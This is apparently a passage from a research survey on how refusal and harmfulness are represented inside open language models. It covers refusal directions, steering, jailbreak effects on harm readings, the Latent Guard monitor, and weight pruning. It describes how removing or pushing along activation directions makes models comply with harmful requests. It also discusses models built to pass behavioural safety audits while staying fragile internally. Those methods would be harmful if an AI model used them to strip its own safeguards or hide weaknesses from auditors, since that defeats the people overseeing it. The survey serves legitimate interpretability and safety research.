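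How often this would matter in practice depends on how many real prompts lie near a steep boundary. The experiment creates activations that may not correspond to any text, while a chatbot user can only reach activations that text produces.

A large jump in output also doesn't imply a large jump in danger. When the model's prediction for the sentence about the house switches from "quiet" to "a", the final activation moves a long way, but the output becomes no more dangerous. Changing one digit in a set of instructions could affect safety far more while moving the final activation less. The distance d(α) measures how far apart two outputs are in the model's final activations. It doesn't measure refusal, judged harmfulness or actual danger.

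### Why the output resists small changes

One explanation is that models need to correct errors in their own activations. A model probably represents more features than its activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then have to overlap slightly, so each active feature adds a little unwanted signal to others. Later layers would have to suppress this noise to compute reliably, and this would also suppress other small disturbances.

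This theory predicts that plateaus surround the activations a model really produces more than they surround random points nearby. It also predicts that pushing an activation towards another real one changes the output sooner than pushing it towards a random point. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found both in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. At the layer they altered, where activations have a typical length of about 56, the output changed fastest on average after a push of 20.6 towards a real activation, compared with 26.2 towards a random point drawn to match the mean and spread of real ones.

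They also built artificial activations from features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations down into a small number of active features. Pushing towards the best of these artificial activations had almost the same effect as pushing towards real ones, with the fastest change after 21.7. But the plateaus around the artificial activations were less pronounced, so the list of features lacked something that makes real activations stable.

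Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that, besides error correction, training might simply produce broad areas of robustness, or a model might pull stray activations back towards the region that ordinary text occupies. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) describes something like this second process, in which residual-stream activations follow "self-correcting" paths through the layers. Under any of these explanations, plateaus should be clearer when more layers lie between the push and the measurement. Shinkle and Heimersheim found this pattern in *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge* (2025).

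### Why equal pushes have unequal effects

Two pushes of the same length can have very different effects, because a model is much more sensitive in some directions than in others. Activations in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model have 4,096 dimensions, so a random push typically has only 1/√4096, or 1/64, of its length along any given direction. If only a few directions matter, a random push moves the activations very little along them, while a chosen push can move them entirely along one.

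*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) measured these sensitivities for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the harmless prompt "The capital of France is". For small pushes to the input embedding, the final activation moved about 615 units per unit of push in the most sensitive direction, 387 in the second, 31 in the fiftieth and almost zero in the last. These figures imply that a push in a random direction would move it between 12 and 53 units per unit of push (root mean square). A push in the most sensitive direction therefore moves the activation at least ten times as far as a typical random push of the same size.

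The effect of a larger push also depends heavily on its direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that pushes in the most responsive directions could change next-token probabilities about 70 times as much as pushes in the least responsive. They also compared directions for recognisable concepts with mixtures of two such directions. For example, they found a direction for gender by averaging the differences between the activations for sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

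Let u and v be the parts of a push along two directions, each measured in units of the push that ends the plateau along that direction alone. They modelled the edge of the plateau as

u^p + v^p = 1

If p = 2, the edge is a circle, and a mixture ends the plateau at the same total length as a pure push. If p is greater than 2, the mixture has to be longer. The median p was 2.30 for pairs of concept directions in Gemma-2-9B and 2.02 for pairs of random ones. An even mixture has to be √2 · 2^(−1/p) times as long as a pure push, which is only about 5% longer when p = 2.30. Concept directions therefore differ only slightly from random ones in this respect. The true difference may be larger, because the measured directions only approximate whatever features the model uses. In a toy network whose features were known exactly, p was between 3 and 3.4.

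The results also depend on which random pushes are used for comparison. Earlier experiments suggested that the errors sparse autoencoders make when reconstructing activations disturb a model's predictions abnormally. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim found that the effect no longer looked abnormal when compared with more realistic random pushes. A large gap between the effects of chosen and random pushes may therefore arise partly because the random ones are unlike anything the model normally encounters.

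### Jumps caused by rounding

At extremely small scales, the output changes in jumps because computers store numbers with limited precision. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that activations vary without jumps applies to exact arithmetic. When Islam and colleagues moved an embedding in microscopic steps, most steps left the final activation exactly the same, and a few made it jump. These jumps are normally far too small to affect an answer.

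Rounding errors matter when two tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues adjusted an input so that the top two tokens had nearly equal scores, then tested a grid of points 10⁻¹⁰ apart. About 16% of neighbouring points had different top tokens. This supports Larsen's suggestion that rounding explains why some refusals flip even at temperature 0.

Islam and colleagues also compared harmful requests with ordinary questions on the Llama chat model and GPT-OSS-20B. The harmful requests were not consistently less stable. Their average rate of change was higher on GPT-OSS-20B but lower on Llama, and their largest movement was smaller on both models. The GPT-OSS comparison used only ten prompts of each kind, and it tested sensitivity to rounding around each prompt, not how abruptly a model changes between a harmful request and a harmless one.

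### Can a Lipschitz bound rule out a jump?

A small enough Lipschitz constant would guarantee that no slight push, chosen or random, could change the output much. Attention has a finite constant only on bounded inputs, which normalisation layers provide in practice, and Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out how steep it can then be. Their bound for a text of n tokens is

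C√n

where C depends on the attention weights and the size of the inputs. (For very long texts, another bound applies that does not grow with n.) On real text in GPT-2 and BERT, another early model, the local steepness grew more slowly, in proportion to n^(1/4). Going from 16 tokens to 256 therefore doubles the measured steepness but quadruples the bound. The pessimism of the bound is justified, since inputs that they designed to be difficult did grow at the √n rate.

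That bound covers one attention layer, but a transformer has many. Each layer adds its result to the residual stream, so if the result can change as much as the layer's input does, the addition can double the bound. Twenty-four such additions would raise it to 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Newhouse and colleagues reduced this growth by taking a weighted average of the stream and each layer's result, and by limiting the size of the model's weights during training. They got the bound below 2 for a tiny model trained on Shakespeare.

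The bound of 10^264 on their larger model guarantees that the output moves by less than 1 only if the input moves by less than 10^−264. The 32-bit numbers commonly used in computing cannot represent any non-zero value below about 10^−45, so the guarantee would cover only identical inputs. Even the bound of 10 that they enforced on a less accurate version does little to limit the effect of changes in wording. Two unrelated token embeddings in that model can easily be 1.4 units apart, so swapping one token could shift the output scores by 14 without breaking the bound. A gap of 14 between two tokens' scores makes one over a million times as likely as the other.

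Lowering the bound can still make a network more robust in practice. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small image classifiers to the same accuracy of about 45%, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. The classifier with the lower bound took larger adversarial changes to the pictures to fool. This benefit was observed, not guaranteed, and both networks are much simpler than a language model.

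### Safe behaviour with a fragile interior

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* that a model that refuses reliably is not necessarily far from complying. They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between what ordinary tests certify and what an internal intervention can cause.

Further training produced an altered version of each of three open models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The altered versions still refused harmful requests in normal use, but a small, specific change to their activations made them comply. Without that change, they complied with 60 direct harmful requests no more often than the originals did. A probe trained on an original model to distinguish refusals from harmful answers also worked almost perfectly on its altered version (AUROC of about 1).

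The researchers then searched for the most damaging push to a middle layer's activations, limiting its size to 6% of their typical length. The search had no access to the direction used in training. A separate classifier judged whether the model had complied with each of 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Original, chosen push | Altered, chosen push | Original, random push | Altered, random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
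| Gemma 2 2B | 3% | 54% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 86% | 5% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48% | 82% | 12% | 7% |

A test with random noise would have made the altered models look about as robust as the originals, or more so. Qwen's 48% shows that a model can be fragile without being trained to be. These figures measure judged compliance, and answers from models this small may be of little use to an attacker.

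The probe did its own task correctly, since it examined activations from the answers, and those answers really were refusals. The difference was visible at the last token of the prompt. On a scale where the original model is 0 and an openly harmful version is 1, the altered models scored 0.98 or 0.99 there at the middle layer, even for requests they went on to refuse. A probe at that position might have detected them. But Jiang and colleagues could construct the scale only because they had trained the openly harmful version themselves, and an outside auditor would not normally have one.

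It is less clear whether someone could exploit this fragility through text alone. A handful of simple jailbreaks gave inconsistent results across the three models. A stronger automated search, run only on Llama, succeeded on 52% of 25 requests for the altered model and 16% for the original. So in at least one case, the internal weakness also made the model easier to attack through text. Anyone who can download a model can alter its activations directly, without such a search.

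Jiang and colleagues built these models deliberately and do not claim that normal training produces them. They ran similar tests on four released safety-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and only Qwen2.5-7B showed a clear difference between pushes in chosen directions and pushes in random ones. It complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests when they pushed it along its refusal direction and 8 when they pushed it in a random direction.

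## Is refusal controlled by a single direction?

In many open chat models, changing the activations along one direction is enough to turn refusals of harmful requests on or off. But other directions can have the same effect, and in some newer models no single direction is enough. Even where one direction controls refusal, the activations can shift gradually along it while the model switches abruptly between refusing and complying.

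### Finding the direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. At a given layer and token position, they calculated

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

r̂ = r / ‖r‖

where ‖r‖ is the length of r. The vector r̂, which has length 1, is the refusal direction. A request's score is the projection of its activation h on that direction:

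s(h) = r̂ · h

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with a harmful mean of (5, 3) and a harmless mean of (2, −1). Then r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful mean scores 5.4 and the harmless mean scores 0.4. A new request with activation (4, 1) scores 3.2, slightly closer to the harmful mean.

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated candidate directions at many layers and positions and kept the one, r, that changed refusal most effectively while disturbing other behaviour least. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga, answering that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the activations' component along r̂ made the models stop refusing most harmful requests,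 and a guard model labelled many of their answers unsafe.

Removing the direction changed little else. Scores on tests of knowledge and arithmetic barely moved in the largest model of each family, but scores on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about misinformation and conspiracy theories, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

The same study shows that one direction does not fully determine refusal. With that direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 requests when run without its default instructions, but to only 22.6% when run with them.

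### Other directions that work

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found whole regions of them, called concept cones. A cone contains every direction of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

where the b's are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and the λ's are zero or positive, with at least one above zero. With two b's the cone is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is the corner of a box extended outwards. The aim was for every direction in the cone to meet two conditions. Pushing further along it should steadily raise the probability of refusal, and removing it should stop refusals of harmful requests without affecting harmless ones.

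Every model tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families had cones of up to five dimensions. Among 256 directions sampled from each cone, the weakest were less effective in cones with more dimensions, especially in smaller models.

Perpendicular directions may still be part of the same mechanism, because later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction could weaken a perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore looked for pairs of directions where removing either one did not change the other's cosine similarity with the activations at any layer. They found several such directions that affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together had a greater effect than removing the direction calculated from averages.

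*SOM Directions Are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2026) found closely related refusal directions instead of perpendicular ones. It used a self-organising map, which spreads a grid of points through a cloud of data so that neighbouring points represent similar examples. Subtracting the harmless mean from each point gives a direction. A map with only one point settles at the harmful mean, so it gives the original refusal direction. Across eight models, removing several directions instead of one raised the share of requests that got harmful answers by 6 to 73 percentage points. Some of that increase may come from the fact that Piras and colleagues tried many combinations of directions and kept the most effective.

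### Does one direction suffice in larger models?

Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that removing a single direction had less effect in larger Qwen 3 models. After the direction calculated from averages was removed, the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 80% of requests, up from 20% without any change. The figure was 51% at 4 billion parameters, 7% at 8 billion and 6% at 14 billion. Removing five directions found by another method raised it to 73% at 8 billion parameters but only 19% at 14 billion.

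Size alone cannot explain this, because Arditi and colleagues found an effective direction in a 72-billion-parameter model. Qwen 3 models also write out their reasoning before they answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that this reasoning partly counteracts a change to the activations unless the model rewrites the reasoning with the change in place. Refusal in these models therefore depends on both their current activations and the text they have already written.

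Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, two older models that do not reason in this way. One dimension was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, although different calculations produced different directions that worked about equally well. When they instructed the models to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion, even five dimensions did not reliably control the refusals. So the "refusal direction" in these models controls refusals that come from safety training, but not every refusal.

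Two other arguments against a single direction are weaker. *Refusal Steering* (2025) found that the refusal vector in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model has sizeable values in many coordinates. A single direction can have non-zero values in every coordinate, as (0.6, 0.8) does in the example above, so this finding is weak support for the paper's interpretation that refusal is not concentrated in one direction.

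Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, argue that refusal is nonlinear. They reduced the activations of six small models to a few dimensions and measured how well harmful and harmless requests separated, on a scale where 0 means complete overlap and −1 means very strong separation. Their best scores ranged from −0.40 to −0.51 with a linear method and from −0.65 to −0.89 with nonlinear methods. They found smaller clusters within the harmful requests. But the nonlinear methods are designed to keep neighbours together and can exaggerate the gaps between groups. A flat boundary might still separate the original activations well. The clusters could also reflect the topics of the requests, and they do not show which differences cause a refusal.

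### Different reasons for refusing

Models also decline requests because they lack information, have no body or cannot understand the question. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for two different kinds typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Repeated estimates of the same direction had a similarity of about 0.95 or above, so the differences between kinds were not sampling noise.

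Yet at the highest strength, pushing along any of the eleven directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests. The refusals differed mainly in the reason given. Directions for requests beyond a model's abilities produced statements about being a text-based AI, while safety directions produced warnings about crime and harm.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) gives an example from the same model. One push made it refuse to help with learning Spanish because this was "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor", and another made it reply that a language model cannot personally learn. These pushes had a much weaker overall effect, inducing refusal on only 16% and 14% of 50 harmless questions. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise found distinct directions for refusing from ignorance and for safety.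 Both directions generally raised refusal rates, most strongly in Llama.

Removing directions produced larger differences than adding them. In Joad and colleagues' tests on Gemma, removing the direction for any one kind stopped at most 14.1% of refusals in a mixed set of requests, while removing a direction calculated from all eleven kinds stopped 81.1%. They conclude that the kinds share a common core, and an analysis with sparse autoencoders supports this.

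Geometry may explain part of the difference between adding a refusal direction and removing it. Suppose two refusal directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Pushing an activation 100 units along the first also moves it 50 units along the second, which may be enough to trigger refusal. But if an activation extends 1 unit along the second direction, removing the first still leaves it extending 0.75 units along the second.

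### Training and persona

The refusal direction may partly reflect the phrases that models learn to refuse with. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, using a measure called stable rank. For a matrix whose singular values (its strengths along perpendicular directions) are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, starting with the largest,

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

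The stable rank of the matrix is 1 if all its rows point the same way, and it rises as they spread over more directions. Labunets proved that for a matrix recording the first token of each training refusal, the stable rank equals 1 divided by the fraction of refusals that begin with the most common token. It is 1 if every refusal begins with the same token, and 16 if the refusals are split evenly among 16 first tokens.

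Since training adjusts activations to produce these openings, repetitive openings could confine refusal to a few directions. To test this, Labunets trained versions of the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings, and compared them after each refused at least 60% of the time. With more varied openings, the activations had a higher stable rank and removing one direction reduced refusal less. The experiment used only one small model and did not test removing several directions, but it suggests that developers could make refusal less one-dimensional by varying the openings, without changing which requests the model refuses.

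Refusal also depends on the persona a model adopts. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) pushed Llama-3.1-8B's activations towards a compliant persona, and its refusal rate on 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. The persona direction had a cosine similarity of only −0.18 with the refusal direction, so it was not simply the refusal direction reversed. However, 56.2% of the responses were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, so much of the drop in refusals did not reflect useful compliance.

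Zhong and Li suppressed refusal by pushing the activations along the persona direction at layer 20. Removing the activations' component along that direction at the same layer brought refusal back to 96.8%, which they see as evidence that persona gates refusal in the late layers. But this removal largely undid the push. Removing the component two layers later restored refusal to 85.9%, compared with 1.6% when they removed a random direction, though this could also have undone much of the push. The experiment clearly shows that a push along a direction other than the refusal direction can suppress refusal. It is weaker evidence that persona controls refusal in ordinary use.

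### A gradual score and an abrupt decision

The refusal score itself is very smooth. Because r̂ has length 1, the scores of two activations a distance d apart differ by at most d, so the score's Lipschitz constant is 1. Moving an activation by α along r̂ raises its score by exactly α.

Later layers then combine this score with everything else in the activations. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) traced this process for one fixed push that lowered refusal from 98.44% to 3.13%. Refusal still fell to 9.38% when the researchers let the push travel through only 4.12% of the connections they considered. Blocking those connections returned refusal to 98.44%, even with the push still in place. The same shift in score can therefore lead to refusal or compliance, depending on how later layers process it.

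The choice of words can add abruptness too, as in the earlier example of an answer that opens with either a refusal or compliance. Suppose a push of strength α changes the gap between the two openings' scores in a straight line, a + kα. Softmax then gives

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + kα))

Raising the chance of refusal from 10% to 90% requires increasing α by about 4.4/k, which is 44 units of strength when k is 0.1 and 0.44 units when k is 10. A system that always picks the likelier opening switches at α = −a/k. In a real model, the gap may not change linearly with α, and the plateaus described earlier could make the change in refusal even steeper.

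### How refusal rates respond to stronger pushes

Joad and colleagues measured refusal at several strengths, using 100 requests that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer. The table shows their results for a direction calculated from a general set of harmful requests.

| Model | Strength of push | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10 | 95% | 25% |
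| Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 97% | 59% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60 | 100% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 44% | 26% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5 | 49% | 29% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 58% | 31% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.5 | 99% | 100% |

The strengths are not comparable between models because their activations differ in scale. The starting rates are unusual because Joad and colleagues chose requests so that the unmodified models would get half of each group wrong. Llama's measured rates of 44% and 26% differ from the intended 50%, which suggests that its answers or their labels changed between runs.

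Gemma's refusals of harmless requests rose fairly gradually, by 34 percentage points between strengths of 10 and 30 and by another 40 between 30 and 60. Llama's rose by only 5 points between 0 and 1, then by 69 points between 1 and 2.5. Its average rise per unit of strength was about nine times as large over the second interval. There are no measurements between 1 and 2.5, so the rise there could have been steady or sudden.

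The eleven directions also differed more in their effects at moderate strengths than at high ones. At a strength of 30, the share of harmless requests that Gemma refused ranged from 38%, with directions for requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities, to 82%, with the direction for unqualified professional advice.

Even a gradual curve does not show that individual decisions change gradually. Each request could switch abruptly from an answer to a refusal at its own threshold, and the refusal rate at a given strength would then be the share of requests whose thresholds had been passed. On this reading, 34% of the harmless requests on Gemma have thresholds between strengths 10 and 30. To test this, researchers would need to increase the strength in small steps and sample each request many times at every step.

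Projections onto the direction can also track refusal without steering. *Refusal Steering* reports a correlation of up to 0.835 between the projection and a measure of refusal confidence on sensitive topics. A straight line would then account for about 70% of the variation in confidence, although testing on the data used to find the direction may have inflated the figure. The correlation suggests a graded relationship across requests, but again doesn't show one within a single request.

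Refusal can fall and then rise again as a push gets stronger. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested pushes for concepts that suppress refusal, using 18 strengths on 200 harmful requests. The average refusal score reversed in this way for some concepts, more often in Llama and Ministral than in Qwen. The paper suggests that strong pushes may take activations outside their normal range. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows in a theoretical analysis that some token probabilities can rise steadily with strength, while others can rise and then fall.

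Measurements of refusal become less reliable at high steering strengths, which makes these reversals harder to interpret. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared a keyword-based refusal detector with an independent judge. Agreement between the two fell to 60% at a strength of 10 and 50% at 20, where many outputs had collapsed into repetition that the detector did not count as refusal.

### Refusal and danger

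Pushing a model along the refusal direction can change its response without changing how dangerous an answer would be. Gemma, for example, refused to discuss yoga after such a push, although the topic was still harmless. The request stays the same, and a full answer would be equally useful to the user whether the model's score along that direction was high or low.

A model is also not necessarily more likely to refuse more harmful requests. Joad and colleagues built one direction from sparse-autoencoder features linked to refusing help with crime. Steering Llama strongly along this direction made it refuse 98% of harmless requests but only 59% of harmful ones. Some of the remaining responses may have been incoherent, but if the direction reliably measured danger, steering along it would not make Llama refuse harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

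It is also unclear what the direction represents in ordinary use. Arditi and colleagues named it for its effect, and acknowledge that it might stand for a concept such as "harm" or "danger". Their calculation compares harmful requests with harmless ones, so it could pick up any consistent difference between them. Joad and colleagues compared harmless requests that a model had refused with harmless requests that it had answered. In Gemma, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4 with the usual refusal direction, depending on the data. If the usual direction represented only the decision to refuse, the two should have been much closer. Part of it may instead represent the model's estimate of how harmful a request is, which other researchers have tried to isolate as a separate harmfulness direction.

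In either case, the score does not measure actual danger. Labunets trained a model to refuse harmless chemistry questions, and removing a single direction then reduced those refusals too.

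## Do models represent harmfulness separately from refusal?

In the open models that researchers have examined, some activations reflect how harmful a request looks, and others reflect whether the model is about to refuse it. The two usually agree, because models refuse most requests that look harmful, but they differ when a model refuses an innocent request or answers a dangerous one. It is less clear how much the harmfulness activations affect a model's behaviour, or whether they reflect more than the wording of the request.

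### Two tokens, two readings

Chat software wraps the user's message in a template, whose closing tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the model's answer should begin. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) compares activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the template. Attention can bring information from the whole request to both tokens.

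Zhao and colleagues grouped the activations for requests that the model handled as intended into two clusters, one for refused harmful requests and one for answered harmless requests. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model had answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the harmless one. At the last template token, the pattern reversed. The activations therefore grouped by harmfulness at the instruction token and by the model's behaviour at the template token.

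Some of those mistakes may not have been real compliance. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, point out that Zhao and colleagues labelled some requests using runs with an altered prompt format. When Mishra and colleagues repeated this on 18 models, the altered format mostly made the output incoherent, and refusals fell without a rise in compliance. For Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful requests counted as accepted grew from 39 to 226, mostly because of this incoherent output.

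Mishra and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on the altered format. They took pairs of models, A and B, and looked only at requests that one refused and the other answered. Let π_AB be the chance that A's harm score is higher for a request that A refused than for one that A answered, and let π_BA be the same for B. Their measure is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If the two models' scores were identical on every request, π_AB = 0.7 would imply π_BA = 0.3, and Π would be 0. A positive Π means each model's score follows its own refusals. The median Π across 78 pairs of models was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last template token. For comparison, a model's own probability of opening with a refusal word gave 0.45.

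The distinction between the two tokens therefore holds well beyond the first models tested, but it depends on the layer. In roughly the first 40% of layers, the template token tracked refusal no better than the instruction token did. The template token's link to refusal appeared around the middle of the network and grew stronger towards the end.

The scores at the instruction token and the template token disagreed on a request for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered the request, and only the instruction-token score flagged it. Gemma-3-12B refused it, and only the template-token score flagged it. Llama's harm score at the instruction token was independent of its behaviour but wrong, presumably because of the word "murder".

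### Steering along each direction

Zhao and colleagues calculated the harmfulness direction the same way as the refusal direction, but at the last instruction token. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 according to their slides.

Pushing harmless requests along either direction made the models refuse them, so refusals alone could not show what each direction represents. To separate the two, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Their slides give these examples:

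| Request | Push | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Towards harmfulness | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Towards refusal | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Away from harmfulness | No |
| Make a bomb | Towards refusal | No |

Pushing the model along the harmfulness direction changed its replies as we would expect if the push altered its estimate of harm. The same push made the model say "Certainly" here and refuse in ordinary use, so it does not simply favour refusal words.

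The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. The push changed the reply about the bomb from "Certainly" to "No" and left the reply about the cake at "No". Zhao and colleagues conclude from the cake reply that the refusal direction generally leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. But if the push makes "No" more likely whatever the request, we can't tell from the replies whether that judgement changed.

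### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm reading into a monitor called Latent Guard, which compares a new request with the average harmful and harmless requests. Let h_ℓ be the new request's activation at the last instruction token after layer ℓ, with ℓ = 0 for the initial embedding. Let μ_ℓ⁺ and μ_ℓ⁻ be the mean activations at that layer for harmful and harmless training requests. For a model with L layers,

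score = (1 / (L + 1)) · the sum over ℓ = 0, …, L of [cos(h_ℓ, μ_ℓ⁺) − cos(h_ℓ, μ_ℓ⁻)]

Latent Guard flags the request if the score is zero or higher. For example, if the differences in three layers were 0.02, −0.01 and 0.05, the score would be their average, 0.02, and Latent Guard would flag the request. In the original recipe, μ_ℓ⁺ comes from about 100 harmful requests, most of which the model refused, and μ_ℓ⁻ comes from 100 harmless ones it answered.

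This score is smooth. Cosine similarity ignores length, so we can scale every vector to length 1, marked with a hat. Each layer then contributes

ĥ_ℓ · (μ̂_ℓ⁺ − μ̂_ℓ⁻)

The Lipschitz constant of this contribution is at most the length of the difference in brackets, which is √(2 − 2c) if the two means have cosine similarity c. If c = 0.98, this length is 0.2, so moving the scaled activation by 0.1 changes that layer's contribution by at most 0.02. Like the simple probe described earlier, Latent Guard therefore gives very similar scores to requests with very similar activations.

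Zhao and colleagues reported that Latent Guard performed about as well as, or better than, Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3. They also found that training a model further to accept harmful requests barely changed its harm reading. Later tests on reworded requests were much less favourable. Mishra and colleagues found that a simple classifier based on word counts ranked those requests better in all 15 models.

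### Do jailbreaks lower the harm reading?

Latent Guard is most useful if the harm reading stays high when a jailbreak stops the model from refusing. Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal reading was low for jailbreak prompts overall, but the harm reading was still high for some of them.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that effective jailbreaks do lower the harm reading. They tested 26 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests, using seven older models. They found a harmfulness direction by pairing each harmful question with a harmless rewrite that kept most of its words and structure, then averaging the differences in activation at the end of the instruction. In most of the models, activations aligned clearly less with this direction for successful jailbreaks than for the same kinds of request without a jailbreak.

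However, the two jailbreak types that lowered the reading most were not the most successful. Another type succeeded more than 95% of the time on Qwen1.5 14B while lowering the reading relatively little.

Ball and colleagues also tested whether this fall helps jailbreaks succeed. They calculated the average shift in activations that each type of jailbreak causes, then subtracted it while the model processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded. On Vicuna 13B, this cut the success rate from 100% to about 2%. Subtracting the shift without its component along the harmfulness direction cut the rate only to 48%, and subtracting a random vector cut it to 66%. The harmfulness component therefore accounted for much of the reduction on this model, but not all of it. On MPT 7B, the component hardly mattered: the success rate was 5% when they kept it and 7% when they removed it.

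These findings are compatible, partly because a harm reading can fall without crossing the boundary between harmful and harmless. Suppose the reading is normally 0.5 for harmful requests and the boundary is 0. A jailbreak that lowers the reading to 0.2 still leaves it on the harmful side. The 2025 preprint by Zhao and colleagues describes some jailbreaks as lowering refusal signals without "reversing" the internal belief of harmfulness, while the conference abstract says "suppressing" instead. A partial fall conflicts only with the abstract's wording.

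Different jailbreaks may also work in different ways. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction. It plots attacks by their readings on both, and different classes of attack fall in separate regions. If jailbreaks do differ in this way, the results depend on which ones researchers include. *HARC* then trains models so that the two directions move together.

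The two studies may also not have measured the same thing. Ball and colleagues checked their direction by showing that adding it made models refuse harmless questions, but a refusal direction would pass that check too. Part of the fall they measured might therefore be in the refusal signal. They repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the tokens in the instruction and reached similar conclusions, although the falls were smaller in every model except MPT 7B.

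### One mechanism for many kinds of harm?

The best evidence that harmfulness is a coherent thing inside models comes from how they produce harmful answers. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of activations. For each weight W they calculated

I = W · ∂L/∂W

where L is the negative log-probability of a harmful answer. Setting W to zero changes L by roughly −I, so a weight with a strongly negative I helps to produce the answer. After averaging I over many harmful answers, they set the most strongly negative weights to zero, except for those that were also important for ordinary tasks.

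They needed to remove only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The models then gave far fewer harmful answers, even when jailbroken. They kept most of their other abilities, but followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions.

The effect carried over between very different kinds of harm. Orgad and colleagues used malware requests to identify a set of weights, and removing those weights also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. They excluded any training request that overlapped with the category they tested. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped substantially with each other but hardly at all with the weights for answering trivia questions.

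However, this shared mechanism is for generating harmful answers, not for recognising harmful requests. After the removal, the models could still detect harmful requests, refuse them and explain their risks. Orgad and colleagues also identified weights for each of those abilities, and the sets were largely separate. So the study suggests that generating harmful answers is a third ability, which a model can lose while still recognising and refusing harmful requests.

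This unity may also come from training. Removing harmful generation without damaging other abilities was easier in safety-trained models than in earlier versions of the same models. In OLMo 3 7B, this separation went beyond refusal only after training began to use preferences between answers. Orgad and colleagues also stress that the weights are necessary but not sufficient for harmful generation, since a model with only those weights does not work at all. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers.

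The study's two versions differ on whether the same weights explain emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more generally. The abstract of the ICML version, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, argues that they do. The full text of the other version reports that removing the harmful-response weights did not reduce emergent misalignment, but removing a different set did. On that evidence, the mechanism covers many kinds of harmful answer but not every kind of misbehaviour.

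### Directions for kinds of harm

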